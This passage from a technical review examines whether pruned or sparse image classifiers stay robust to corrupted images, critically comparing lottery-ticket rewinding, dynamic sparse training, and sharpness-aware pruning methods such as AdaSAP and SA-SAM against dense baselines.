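Diffenderfer and colleagues didn't test any networks on ImageNet, and the follow-up study tested pruned networks only on CIFAR-10. Rewinding on ImageNet takes a lot of compute but is possible. *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022) pruned ResNet-50 on ImageNet in 12 rounds of 20% each to study what information a mask contains.

The most relevant ImageNet evidence comes from Liebenwein and colleagues, who also used a form of learning-rate rewinding. Their ResNet-18 still had a much lower average prune potential on corrupted images than on clean ones. Diffenderfer and colleagues reply that the harm was greater in smaller networks, as the CARD hypothesis predicts. This explanation fits the tiny ResNet-20 but fits VGG16 less well, because VGG16 is large for a CIFAR-10 network and its prune potential still fell to zero on its worst corruption. The two studies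 also measured different things, and an average over 15 corruptions can hide a loss on one of them.

Later results are mixed. In *Can You Win Everything with a Lottery Ticket?* (2022), Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that tickets at suitable sparsities could match or beat dense networks on shifted data, although some shifts remained a problem. *When Layers Play the Lottery, all Tickets Win at Initialization* (2023) reports tests of networks with whole layers removed before training. Most were more robust than the dense versions, but 5 of 14 configurations were less robust, and the shallower ResNet-32 fell below its dense version as more layers were removed. The "robust tickets" described in *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2024) mainly address adversarial attacks, so they provide little evidence about robustness to noise or fog.

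The clearest contrary evidence comes from *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets* (Kim, 2026). Kim trained a dense ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, removed the smallest weights in one step, reset the rest to their original random values and retrained them. At 80% sparsity, clean accuracy fell by only 0.16 points, but accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell by 1.57, from 65.71% to 64.14%. At 95% sparsity, clean accuracy fell by 1.24 points and CIFAR-10-C accuracy by 4.19. A WideResNet at 80% sparsity lost 1.17 points on clean images and 3.54 on corrupted ones.

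Diffenderfer and colleagues made their tickets by pruning over several cycles, which their own experiments suggest works better than removing all the weights in one step. But Kim also tested iterative magnitude pruning at 80% sparsity, in a separate comparison with its own dense baseline. Corrupted accuracy fell from 72.42% to 71.40%, while weight rewinding at the same sparsity had raised it by 0.7 points in the earlier study. The one-step tickets also scored almost the same with their original starting weights (71.27%) as with new random ones (71.18%). The small advantage of weight rewinding therefore doesn't seem reliable, even on CIFAR-10 with the same type of network. Kim didn't test learning-rate rewinding, so its larger advantage still needs independent replication, ideally with a dense network that trains for as long.

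## Networks kept sparse throughout training

Rewinding finds a sparse network by training a large one many times, which makes it hard to tell whether sparsity or the extra training improves robustness. Dynamic sparse training mostly avoids this problem because it starts with a sparse network and trains it once, changing which weights are in use along the way. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2024) propose in *Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* that, at low sparsity, this method makes networks more robust to corrupted images than dense training does. In a March 2025 revision, they compare the two on nine tests. The sparse networks almost always did better, but on images the gain was usually less than one percentage point.

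### The remove-and-regrow loop

Training has four steps:

1. Choose a random set of weights to be active, and set the rest to zero.
2. Train the active weights for a fixed number of steps.
3. Remove the active weights with the smallest absolute values.
4. Activate other weights in their place, then return to step 2.

A layer with room for 1,000 weights and a target sparsity of 40% has 600 active weights. If each update removes 10% of them, the layer loses 60 weights and gains 60 elsewhere. In the CIFAR experiments, these updates happened every 500 steps, or once per pass through the training images.

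Wu and colleagues used four versions of the loop, which differ in how they choose new weights and how many they keep active. The last column shows the share of weights active during training in the CIFAR experiments, for a target sparsity of 40%.

| Method | How the original method chooses new weights | Active weights |
|---|---|---|
| SET | At random | 60% throughout |
| RigL | Largest gradients | 60% throughout |
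| MEST | At random | 66% at first, falling gradually to 60% |
| GraNet | Largest gradients | 80% at first, falling to 60% by the middle of training |

A large gradient means changing the weight would quickly reduce the training loss. To find these weights, RigL also has to calculate gradients for inactive weights, so its updates briefly need computation for the full network. GraNet reaches its target by growing fewer weights than it removes. To make the methods easier to compare, Wu and colleagues removed weights by absolute value in all four and tried MEST and GraNet with both kinds of regrowth.

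At very low sparsity, the loop could make most weights active at some point during training, so the result may be closer to a dense network whose weights are occasionally inactive than to a heavily pruned one. With 10% sparsity, for example, a layer with room for 1,000 weights has 900 active and 100 inactive. An update that removes 10% of the active weights replaces 90 of them, almost as many as were inactive.

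### Nine tests against dense training

The table gives corrupted accuracy for the versions with gradient-based regrowth.

| Test set | Network | Sparsity | Dense | RigL | MEST | GraNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | VGG16 | 40% | 73.32% | 73.64% | 73.47% | 73.32% |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet-34 | 40% | 51.65% | 52.56% | 52.56% | 51.78% |
| TinyImageNet-C | EfficientNet-B0 | 40% | 15.42% | 16.46% | 16.50% | 15.82% |
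| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 10% | 38.38% | 38.70% | 38.64% | 38.72% |
| ImageNet-C-bar | ResNet-50 | 10% | 40.38% | 41.44% | 40.50% | 41.07% |
| ImageNet-3DCC | ResNet-50 | 10% | 43.62% | 44.08% | 43.87% | 44.46% |
| ImageNet-C | DeiT-base | 10% | 54.68% | 54.73% | 55.15% | 54.94% |
| UCF101 video | 3D ResNet-50 | 10% | 51.14% | 52.71% | 53.00% | 53.57% |
| UCF101 video | I3D | 10% | 53.58% | 55.00% | 56.30% | 55.21% |

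TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with smaller pictures. ImageNet-C-bar contains corruptions that Mintun and colleagues chose to be unlike the standard ones, and ImageNet-3DCC uses the three-dimensional layout of each scene to create its corruptions. DeiT is a transformer, a type of network that relates patches of the picture to one another. The last two networks recognize actions in videos, and the corruptions in their test videos include frozen and shuffled frames as well as noise and blur.

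Sparse methods beat dense training in 26 of 27 comparisons and tied in the other, where GraNet and the dense VGG16 both scored 73.32%. The paper's claim that every sparse method won every test is therefore not quite accurate. The median gain is 0.34 points on the seven image tests, and the gains on video are larger, from 1.42 to 2.72 points.

The paper also reports a relative gain of nearly 25% for MEST on ImageNet-C under the most severe impulse and Gaussian noise, but doesn't give the increase in percentage points. Averaged over all corruptions and severities, the same network gained 0.26 points. Still, the sparse networks did especially well on noise, where Hooker and colleagues' 90%-sparse networks had done especially badly.

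### Is the gain specific to corrupted images?

The summary of the nine tests omits clean accuracy, so we can't calculate the difference in excess error. The sparse networks may simply be slightly more accurate on all images. *Rigging the Lottery* (2019), which introduced RigL, found that some 50%-sparse networks beat the dense network's 94.1% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

Wu and colleagues tested their ImageNet networks on ImageNet-v2, a newer set of uncorrupted photographs. Accuracy on this set can roughly substitute for the missing clean accuracy. The next table shows each method's gain over dense training in percentage points.

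| Method | ImageNet-v2 | ImageNet-C | Extra gain on ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RigL | −0.15 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| MEST | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| GraNet | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

GraNet improved ResNet-50's accuracy by the same amount on ordinary photographs as on corrupted ones, so by this measure it didn't make the network any more robust. RigL's gain appears to be specific to corrupted images, though it is small.

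A further experiment tested image segmentation, which labels every pixel, on both clean and corrupted images. With SET at 10% sparsity, pixel accuracy rose by 0.01 points on clean images and 0.59 on corrupted ones. But mean intersection over union, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap the true ones, rose by 0.76 points on clean images and 0.49 on corrupted ones. Whether sparsity helped more on corrupted images therefore depends on which score is used.

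Augmentation also reduces the benefit of sparse training, as it did for lottery tickets. SET raised accuracy on CIFAR-100-C from 51.68% to 52.60% without Mixup, a method that blends pairs of training images. With Mixup, the gain was about four-fifths smaller, from 54.75% to 54.93%. Wu and colleagues nevertheless call the two methods complementary.

### Could the gains be random variation?

Wu and colleagues trained the CIFAR and TinyImageNet networks three times each but report no standard deviations in the nine-test summary. They mention no repeated runs on ImageNet.

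Other experiments suggest how much accuracy on clean images may vary between training runs. Sui, Mohapatra and colleagues (2026), in *BARTER*, trained small transformers three times with SET. The standard deviation of their accuracy ranged from 0.06 to 0.55 points on CIFAR-100 and from 0.03 to 0.63 points on TinyImageNet, depending on the sparsity. *Dynamic Sparse Training of Diagonally Sparse Networks* (2025) reports much smaller standard deviations on the CIFAR datasets, usually below 0.06 points.

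If the standard deviation across runs is 0.3 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 0.25. Chance could then explain the gains of 0.15 and 0.32 points on CIFAR-10-C, but would be unlikely to explain the gains of 0.91 points on CIFAR-100-C. The ImageNet-C gains of about 0.3 points are even less certain if they come from single runs.

The large number of wins is stronger evidence than any one of these small gains, but the 27 comparisons are not independent. All three sparse methods in each row are compared with the same dense result, so one unlucky dense run could produce three wins. The three ResNet-50 rows also appear to come from the same trained networks, tested on different images. Wu and colleagues chose which sparsity to show in each row, and on CIFAR-10-C they describe good results only at certain sparsities, such as 40%. Sparse training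 probably has a small real benefit, at least on CIFAR-100-C and TinyImageNet-C, but the evidence on ImageNet-C is weak.

### What happens at high sparsity

On CIFAR-100-C and TinyImageNet-C, sparse networks generally did better than dense ones at sparsities from 30% to 70%. The hypothesis covers only low sparsity, and Wu and colleagues leave better methods for very sparse networks to future work. Problems are likely at high sparsity. In Sui and colleagues' experiments, SET at 90% sparsity reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 73.49% to 63.21%. *[Reproducibility Report] Rigging the Lottery* (2021) found that SET's random regrowth can make long training runs unstable at high sparsities.

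One experiment seems to show the opposite. Wu and colleagues trained a simple fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. On corrupted pictures, the dense version scored 19.82%, while SET scored 25.55% at 95% sparsity and 23.44% at 97%, with a standard deviation of 1.79 points at 97%. A newer method, CHTs, scored 27.38% at 95%. These gains are much larger than those in the nine tests, but all of these networks classify corrupted pictures poorly, since random guessing would score 10%. The result may apply only to simple networks with far more weights than they need.

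Later work has not settled the question. Sulyok, Palla and colleagues (2026) report in *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* that networks with three 99%-sparse layers stay robust, but the paper focuses on deleted connections, shuffled weights and adversarial attacks. *NeuroTrails* (2025), which does use ImageNet-C, gives one network several sparse output branches, or heads, and combines their predictions. This network beat an ensemble of complete networks at every corruption severity, though sharing one network among the heads may explain part of its advantage.

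### Do sparse networks ignore fine detail?

Wu and colleagues suggest that sparse networks cope better with noise because they rely less on high frequencies, the fine detail in a picture. They tested this by filtering either the highest or the lowest frequencies out of the test images, with a larger radius $r$ removing more. Without its high frequencies, a picture looks blurred. Without its low frequencies, only outlines remain. (The Fourier heatmaps used on lottery tickets instead add a pattern at one frequency.)

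Removing low frequencies reduced accuracy by similar amounts in sparse and dense networks. With high frequencies removed, the sparse networks were more accurate than the dense ones on CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and ImageNet. On TinyImageNet, this advantage appeared early in training and grew.

The comparison would be stronger if it subtracted any advantage the sparse network already had on unfiltered images. With $A(r)$ for accuracy after filtering, the extra advantage is

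$$D(r)=\big[A_{\text{sparse}}(r)-A_{\text{dense}}(r)\big]-\big[A_{\text{sparse}}(0)-A_{\text{dense}}(0)\big].$$

Only a positive $D(r)$ means that the sparse network depends less on the missing detail. The paper instead compares the accuracies directly.

Even a clearly positive $D(r)$ would show only that less reliance on fine detail correlates with better performance on noisy images. A network that classifies images correctly without fine detail can still misclassify them when noise adds false detail. One could test whether the lower reliance causes the robustness by training dense networks to rely on high frequencies as little as the sparse ones do and checking whether they become as robust.

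The paper's other evidence is a map of the weights in some layers. In sparse networks, the zeros concentrate in particular channels, which Wu and colleagues interpret as the network disconnecting less useful features. But dense networks have very small weights in a similar pattern, and the map does not link those channels to high frequencies.

Relying on low frequencies can also make a network vulnerable to fog, which mainly alters those frequencies. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found that fog greatly reduced accuracy on tasks where networks had learned to depend on low frequencies, and that removing them from the images improved accuracy under fog by up to 40%. If sparse training shifts a network towards low frequencies, it might therefore make the network more robust to noise but less robust to fog.

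Wu and colleagues describe the effect of sparsity as implicit regularization, meaning that removing weights adds regularization. Liebenwein and colleagues instead attribute the harm from pruning to a loss of implicit regularization. Both explanations could be true at different sparsities, but neither group measured the regularization itself.

The nine tests also don't show that the changing connections matter, because they lack a control with the same sparsity and a fixed random mask. AC/DC, which alternates between dense and sparse training, was also reasonably robust in the paper's tests, which suggests that removing and regrowing connections isn't the only way to get the benefit.

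### Keeping the number of weights fixed

In an earlier study, *Understanding the effect of sparsity on neural networks robustness* (2021), Timpl, Entezari and colleagues examined fixed masks. Pruning usually both makes a network sparser and reduces its number of weights, so either change could cause a loss of robustness. Timpl and colleagues kept the number of weights constant by making the network larger as they made it sparser, a method from *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?* (2020).

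For a convolutional layer with $w$ input channels, $w$ output channels and filters of $k \times k$ weights, the number of active weights at sparsity $s$ is

$$N=(1-s)\,k^2w^2 .$$

Timpl and colleagues started with versions of VGG11 and ResNet-18 at a quarter of the usual width, then widened them and removed weights at random before training. Doubling the width multiplies the possible weights by four, so 75% of them must be zero to keep the number of nonzero weights, $N$, the same. Quadrupling the width requires 93.75% sparsity.

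On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, accuracy rose as the networks became wider and sparser, then fell at extreme sparsities. Making networks deeper gave similar results, but VGG networks trained poorly once only about 10% of their weights remained, because too few connections linked one layer to the next. ResNets were less affected, probably because their shortcuts carry information past layers. Accuracy on the worst class didn't fall as sparsity increased, unlike in Hooker and colleagues' pruned networks. Removing the smallest weights after training, without retraining, made accuracy fall at lower sparsities.

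The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because each point on the graphs averages three networks, each tested on 1,000 randomly chosen images. At 70% accuracy, a sample of that size has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The upward trend is more credible than any single point because it appears across several types of corruption.

The experiment by Timpl and colleagues shows that a large sparse network can match or beat a small dense one with equally many weights on corrupted images, as Hoffmann and colleagues' pruned ResNet-50 had also done. Timpl and colleagues conclude that compressed networks lose robustness because they have fewer weights, not because they are sparse. This conclusion is slightly too strong because, as the formula shows, sparsity and width increase together when the number of weights is fixed, and the benefits of a wider network may hide some harm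 from sparsity.

The experiment also helps explain why Wu and colleagues could remove weights without widening their networks. At 10% to 50% sparsity, a standard network probably still has more weights than it needs. Since Timpl and colleagues used fixed random masks, their result is another reason to doubt that dynamic regrowth is essential.

### What a phone or camera would save

A network with 10% sparsity is barely compressed. Wu and colleagues' ResNet-50 went from 25.56 million weights to 23.00 million, and in theory needed 5% fewer operations. Storing a record of which weights remain can cancel the savings. With 8-bit weights and a simple mask of one bit per position, the sparse network takes 26.2 megabytes, more than the dense network's 25.6. At 40% sparsity, VGG16 would shrink from about 15.3 megabytes to 11.3, including its mask.

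These are savings in storage, not time, because Wu and colleagues only simulated sparsity with masks. Some Nvidia chips can skip zeros if two of every four weights are zero, but an irregular 40% mask doesn't fit this pattern.

Sui and colleagues found that sparsity did not speed up training or shrink the saved model on an iPhone 13 Pro Max. A training step took 4,927 milliseconds with RigL at 70% sparsity and 4,815 with a dense network, and both model files contained 3.78 million weights. The trained sparse network would also run no faster than the dense one if the phone still multiplied full-size matrices.

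Sui and colleagues' method, BARTER, physically removes whole channels and attention heads (the parts of a transformer that relate image patches). It moves capacity between layers during training by deleting a unit from one layer and copying a useful unit in another. At 70% sparsity, a training step on the phone took 1,805 milliseconds. At 50% sparsity, the method reached 72.85% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 images, compared with 73.49% for the dense network. Sui and colleagues did not test it on corrupted images, and the gains that Wu and colleagues found in networks missing scattered individual weights may not carry over to a network that loses whole channels.

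## Pruning combined with sharpness-aware training

Sharpness-aware training changes the weight-update rule to make the network less sensitive to small changes in its weights. Unlike augmentation, it needs no altered images. Two groups have combined it with pruning, and both report sparse networks that handle corrupted images better than other pruned networks do. Neither group shows that its sparse networks outperform dense ones trained the same way.

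### Sharpness and the two-step update

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, define sharpness as the largest rise in the training loss $L$ that a small change to the weights $w$ can cause:

$$\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon)-L(w).$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a change to all the weights at once, and the radius $\rho$ limits its overall size. Suppose one network's loss near its minimum is $50w^2$ and another's is $0.5w^2$, where $w$ is a single weight. Both losses are zero at $w=0$, but with $\rho=0.1$ the sharpness is 0.5 for the first network and 0.005 for the second, so the second minimum is much flatter.

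Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has low loss:

$$\min_w \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon).$$

Finding the worst $\epsilon$ exactly would take too long, so each update approximates it in two steps:

1. Compute the gradient $g$ at the current weights and move uphill by a distance $\rho$, to $w+\rho\,g/\|g\|_2$.
2. Compute the gradient there, return to $w$, and use the new gradient to update the weights.

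For example, if the gradient for two weights is (3, 4), its length is 5, and with $\rho=0.05$ the first step adds (0.03, 0.04) to the weights. Each update needs two gradients instead of one, which roughly doubles the computation needed for training.

### What is proved about flatness and what is conjecture

Near a minimum, where the gradient is close to zero, removing a weight $w_i$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 H_{ii}w_i^2$, where $H_{ii}$ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The same removal therefore raises the loss less in a flatter minimum. This approximation holds only for small changes, and removing 90% of a network's weights may move it far outside the radius within which SAM perturbs the weights.

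The argument about changed images starts from the first layer, which multiplies an image $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$. Changing the image by $\delta$ changes the product by $W_1\delta$. Changing the weights by $W_1\delta x^{\top}/\|x\|^2$ instead has exactly the same effect on that image. A network that tolerates small changes to its first-layer weights should therefore tolerate small changes to its images too. Ma and Ying (2021), in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for $n$ training images:

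$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|\nabla_x f(x_i)\|^2\;\le\;\frac{\|W_1\|_2^2}{\min_i\|x_i\|^2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\nabla^2L(w)\big).$$

The left side measures how strongly the network's output $f$ reacts to small changes in the images. The trace on the right adds up the curvatures of the loss, so a flatter minimum lowers the limit. The proof assumes a squared-error loss and a perfect fit to the training data, but image classifiers normally train with cross-entropy. It also concerns small changes to training images and, under further assumptions, to images near them, whereas heavy fog changes an image substantially.

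Other proofs have similar limits. The theorem that Foret and colleagues use to motivate SAM covers new images from the same distribution as the training set, so it does not apply to corrupted ones. *Towards Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization Bounds via Sharpness* (Zou, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) does cover shifted data, but it links sharpness to robustness only for networks with one hidden layer of random weights. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that flatness can also be misleading, giving a case where a published flatness-based guarantee understates the rise in loss more than 210-fold. The link between sharpness and robustness is therefore still a conjecture for a pruned ResNet on ImageNet-C.

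The experimental evidence for that conjecture is mixed. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) reports several cases in which sharper minima had lower error on shifted data. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that networks trained with SAM or other regularization often reached sharper minima than ordinary networks and were still more robust. By contrast, Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, found that SAM cut the largest curvature of a ResNet-18 from 78.8 to 36.2. The last two papers used different measures of sharpness, so whether SAM flattens a network may depend on the measure.

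SAM improves dense networks' accuracy on corrupted images. *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations* (Chen, Hsieh and Gong, 2021) reports that SAM raised a dense ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.7 points on clean ImageNet and 1.9 points on ImageNet-C. In Chen and Zhou's tests, a dense ResNet-18 rose from 74.76% to 76.59% on CIFAR-10-C and from 48.07% to 51.45% on CIFAR-100-C. A fair test of a pruned network trained with SAM therefore compares it with a dense network also trained with SAM.

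### AdaSAP

Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Pruning (AdaSAP), which Bair, Yin and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Pruning for Robust Sparse Networks*, starts from a trained dense network and has three stages:

1. Train for 10 passes through the data, with larger perturbations for the channels that pruning is likely to remove.
2. Remove the lowest-scoring channels a few at a time, while training continues in the same way.
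3. Train the remaining network for 79 more passes with the same perturbation radius everywhere.

The idea is to flatten the loss around unimportant channels before deleting them. Each channel $i$ gets a score $s_i$, such as the overall size of its weights, and a radius

$$\rho_i=\rho_{\max}-\frac{s_i-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}\,(\rho_{\max}-\rho_{\min}).$$

With the usual limits of 0.01 and 2.0, the lowest-scoring channel has a radius of 2.0, the highest-scoring channel has 0.01, and a channel whose score is halfway between has 1.005. The upper limit is much larger than SAM's typical radius of 0.05 because the main experiments use ASAM, a variant that scales each weight's perturbation by the weight's size. This scaling addresses the problem that plain sharpness can change when one layer's weights grow and the next layer's shrink to compensate, even though the network's output stays the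 same.

The table compares AdaSAP with other structured pruning methods on ResNet-50. Taylor pruning estimates how much the loss would change without each channel, GReg-1 gradually increases a penalty on the weights it will remove, and ABCPruner searches for the number of channels to keep in each layer. The last column is AdaSAP's gain on ImageNet-C minus its gain on clean images, in percentage points.

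| Baseline | Weights kept, baseline / AdaSAP | Clean, baseline | Clean, AdaSAP | Corrupted, baseline | Corrupted, AdaSAP | Extra gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 20% / 20% | 73.80% | 74.63% | 35.27% | 37.30% | 1.20 |
| Taylor | 20% / 20% | 73.56% | 74.63% | 33.93% | 37.30% | 2.30 |
| Magnitude | 44% / 40% | 76.83% | 77.27% | 39.27% | 41.23% | 1.52 |
| Taylor | 42% / 40% | 75.85% | 77.27% | 37.84% | 41.23% | 1.97 |
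| GReg-1 | 43% / 40% | 73.72% | 77.27% | 35.04% | 41.23% | 2.64 |
| ABCPruner | 44% / 40% | 73.52% | 77.27% | 36.64% | 41.23% | 0.84 |
| GReg-1 | 62% / 62% | 75.16% | 77.99% | 36.88% | 42.68% | 2.97 |
| Magnitude | 76% / 77% | 77.32% | 78.29% | 40.73% | 43.22% | 1.52 |

AdaSAP gains more on corrupted images than on clean ones in every row. The abstract's gain of up to 6 points matches the comparison with GReg-1 at about 40% of the original size, where the gain on clean images is more than half as large. Bair and colleagues took GReg-1 from earlier work instead of rerunning it, so differences in training could explain part of that gap. Magnitude pruning is a better comparison because it uses the same criterion as AdaSAP for removing channels. AdaSAP beats it by 2.0 to 2.5 points on corrupted images. At 20% of the original size, AdaSAP scored 37.30% ± 0.19 over three runs and magnitude pruning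 scored 35.33% ± 0.18, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, AdaSAP's run took 32 hours, compared with 17 for magnitude pruning.

Most of the gain seems to come from sharpness-aware training itself rather than from adapting the perturbation radius. With uniform ASAM perturbations in all three stages, a network pruned to 41% of its original size reached 40.90% accuracy on ImageNet-C, only 0.33 points below AdaSAP. In another set of runs, which used plain SAM and removed channels by Taylor score, adaptive perturbations raised corrupted accuracy from 37.72% to 38.07% at 43% size and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

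### Does AdaSAP work for the reasons given?

If the warm-up prepared the network for pruning, removing channels should reduce its accuracy less. Bair and colleagues measured the drop before any further training. In networks cut to 43% size, AdaSAP's accuracy fell by 7.5 points, from 67.5% to 60.0%, while ordinary magnitude pruning lost 4.6, from 63.8% to 59.3%. At 20% size the losses were nearly equal, at 20.2 and 20.6 points. AdaSAP's networks were more accurate after pruning because they started out more accurate, rather than because they lost less.

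In one test with plain SAM, perturbing the weights during the final stage, called robustness encouragement, also did little for robustness. Clean accuracy rose from 73.98% to 74.39%, but ImageNet-C accuracy rose only from 35.84% to 35.86%.

The finished networks were only slightly flatter with AdaSAP than with ordinary training. Just after pruning, the largest curvature was 16.8 with the version of AdaSAP designed for speed and 93.8 with ordinary training, but after fine-tuning the values were 7.7 and 8.2. This measurement covers few networks, but it gives little reason to think that a flatter final minimum explains the better results on corrupted images.

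### AdaSAP against the dense network

The dense ResNet-50 scored 77.32% on clean images and 42.46% on ImageNet-C. The next table shows how much AdaSAP's accuracy differed from these figures, in percentage points.

| Weights kept | Change on clean images | Change on corrupted images | Difference in excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2.69 | −5.16 | 2.47 |
| 40% | −0.05 | −1.23 | 1.18 |
| 62% | +0.67 | +0.22 | 0.45 |
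| 77% | +0.97 | +0.76 | 0.21 |

AdaSAP beats the dense network on corrupted images only when it keeps more than half the weights, and even then its accuracy improves slightly more on clean images. At 40% of the dense network's size, its accuracy is practically the same on clean images but 1.23 points lower on corrupted ones, so testing only on clean images would not reveal the loss.

The dense network also had much less training. It trained for 90 passes with an ordinary optimizer, while the pruned networks started from its weights and trained for another 90, with two gradients per update. The extra passes alone probably don't explain AdaSAP's advantage, because the magnitude-pruned network at 76% size had them too and scored 1.73 points below the dense network on ImageNet-C. SAM itself might explain it, since it added 1.9 points to a dense ResNet-50 in the experiment by Chen, Hsieh and Gong,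 more than AdaSAP's largest gain of 0.76. The training recipes differ, so this comparison is only suggestive, but a dense ResNet-50 trained with SAM could well beat every network in the table.

### A perturbation radius that grows with sparsity

In *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026) used sharpness-aware training on their dense network. Their method, SA-SAM, removes individual weights and corrects what they see as a problem with using a fixed radius during pruning.

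Suppose that a dense network has $d$ weights and a perturbation of length $\rho$ moves them all equally. Each then moves by $\rho/\sqrt d$. At sparsity $s$, only $(1-s)d$ weights can move, and each moves by $\rho/\sqrt{(1-s)d}$. Averaged over all $d$ positions, with removed weights counted as zero movement, the change is

$$(1-s)\,\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{(1-s)d}}=\sqrt{1-s}\,\frac{\rho}{\sqrt d}.$$

The average shrinks as sparsity rises, so SA-SAM compensates with a larger radius:

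$$\rho(s)=\frac{\rho_0}{\sqrt{1-s}}.$$

At 90% sparsity, $1/\sqrt{0.1}$ is 3.16, and the starting radius of 0.5 becomes 1.58. For a network with a million weights, the movements are:

| Network | Radius | Movement of each remaining weight | Average over all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| 90% sparse, fixed radius | 0.5 | 0.0016 | 0.00016 |
| 90% sparse, SA-SAM | 1.58 | 0.005 | 0.0005 |

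The argument for the rule depends on counting the removed weights. Compared with the dense network, each remaining weight in this simplified example already moves about three times as far under a fixed radius, and ten times as far under SA-SAM. One could equally argue for shrinking the radius. The rule may still work, but perhaps only because stronger perturbations help. The paper's ablations don't include a control with a larger fixed radius, which would test this.

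Ueno and colleagues also changed how they choose which weights to prune. The classic method, Optimal Brain Damage (OBD), scores a weight by its curvature times its squared size, following the formula for the rise in loss. The new score multiplies curvature by size without squaring, which gives curvature more influence. For example, OBD gives a weight of 0.5 with curvature 1 a score of 0.25, and a weight of 0.1 with curvature 10 a score of 0.1. The new score reverses the order, giving the first weight 0.5 and the second 1.0. Ueno and colleagues approximate the curvature with the squared gradient from one fixed batch of training images.

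### Results at 80% and 90% sparsity

The table compares SA-SAM, using the new score, with the dense network and Hessian-Aware Pruning (HAP). HAP also uses curvature and was usually the strongest baseline. The networks are ResNet-18 on the CIFAR sets and ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The last column compares SA-SAM with the dense network.

| Images | Sparsity | Clean, dense | Clean, HAP | Clean, SA-SAM | Corrupted, dense | Corrupted, HAP | Corrupted, SA-SAM | Difference in excess error |
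|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80% | 96.12% | 95.29% | 96.00% | 78.19% | 75.08% | 77.81% | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 96.12% | 95.76% | 96.12% | 78.19% | 75.88% | 77.74% | 0.45 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80% | 79.93% | 78.46% | 79.49% | 53.37% | 48.97% | 52.63% | 0.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | 90% | 79.93% | 77.01% | 78.80% | 53.37% | 47.22% | 51.16% | 1.08 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80% | 82.91% | 81.27% | 83.14% | 44.58% | 42.13% | 44.45% | 0.36 |
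| ImageNet-100 | 90% | 82.91% | 80.63% | 82.80% | 44.58% | 39.36% | 43.17% | 1.30 |

SA-SAM beats HAP by 1.9 to 3.9 points on corrupted images and by 0.4 to 2.2 on clean ones. It never beats the dense network on corrupted images, but the gaps on CIFAR-10 are no larger than the standard deviations of about half a point. The losses at 90% sparsity on the two harder tasks are probably not noise, though the results are still good for networks with so few weights. The comparison with the dense network is fairer than AdaSAP's, because the dense network was trained with ASAM and the same basic settings.

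The growing radius contributes little to the improvement. Ueno and colleagues replaced ASAM with SA-SAM under four pruning scores at both sparsities on ImageNet-100. Accuracy on corrupted images changed by between −0.52 and +0.80 points, with an average gain of 0.32, and clean accuracy rose by 0.28 on average. At 90% sparsity, the new score with ordinary ASAM reached 42.88% on corrupted images, so choosing which weights to prune by this score accounts for 3.52 of the 3.81 points by which the full method beats HAP.

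The new score also seems to help the pruned network handle low-frequency changes to an image, which appear as broad areas of light and dark. In a Fourier heatmap test on CIFAR-10 at 90% sparsity, error after HAP pruning was, in relative terms, 10.5% higher than the dense network's at low frequencies and 3.5% higher at high ones. With the full method, it was 1.9% and 0.1% higher.

AdaSAP did very badly in these experiments, with 67.69% on CIFAR-10-C at 90% sparsity, but they are not a fair test of it. Ueno and colleagues seem to treat it as a score for choosing individual weights, trained with ordinary ASAM, whereas Bair and colleagues describe it as a way of training that works with any pruning score. The schedule is also very different. At pass $t$ of 220, the target sparsity is

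$$s_t=s_{\text{final}}\left(\frac{t}{220}\right)^3.$$

For a final sparsity of 90%, this gives 11% halfway through training and 35% at pass 160, when the learning rate drops for the last time. The network reaches 90% only in the final pass. Bair and colleagues' recipe allows 79 passes for recovery after pruning, so a method that depends on recovery is at a disadvantage here. The other baselines might also do better with more training at full sparsity.

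### Measured throughput

Ueno and colleagues measured their networks' speed on an Nvidia RTX 3090 graphics card instead of estimating it from the number of weights. On CIFAR-10, the dense network processed 200 images a second, while networks pruned with their method processed 535 at 80% sparsity and 1,423 at 90%. At 90% sparsity, the HAP network reached 1,443 and the AdaSAP version reached 1,680. Speeds differ at the same sparsity because the methods leave different numbers of weights in each layer. On ImageNet-100, the dense network processed 173 images a second, and the network pruned to 90% sparsity with their method processed 449.

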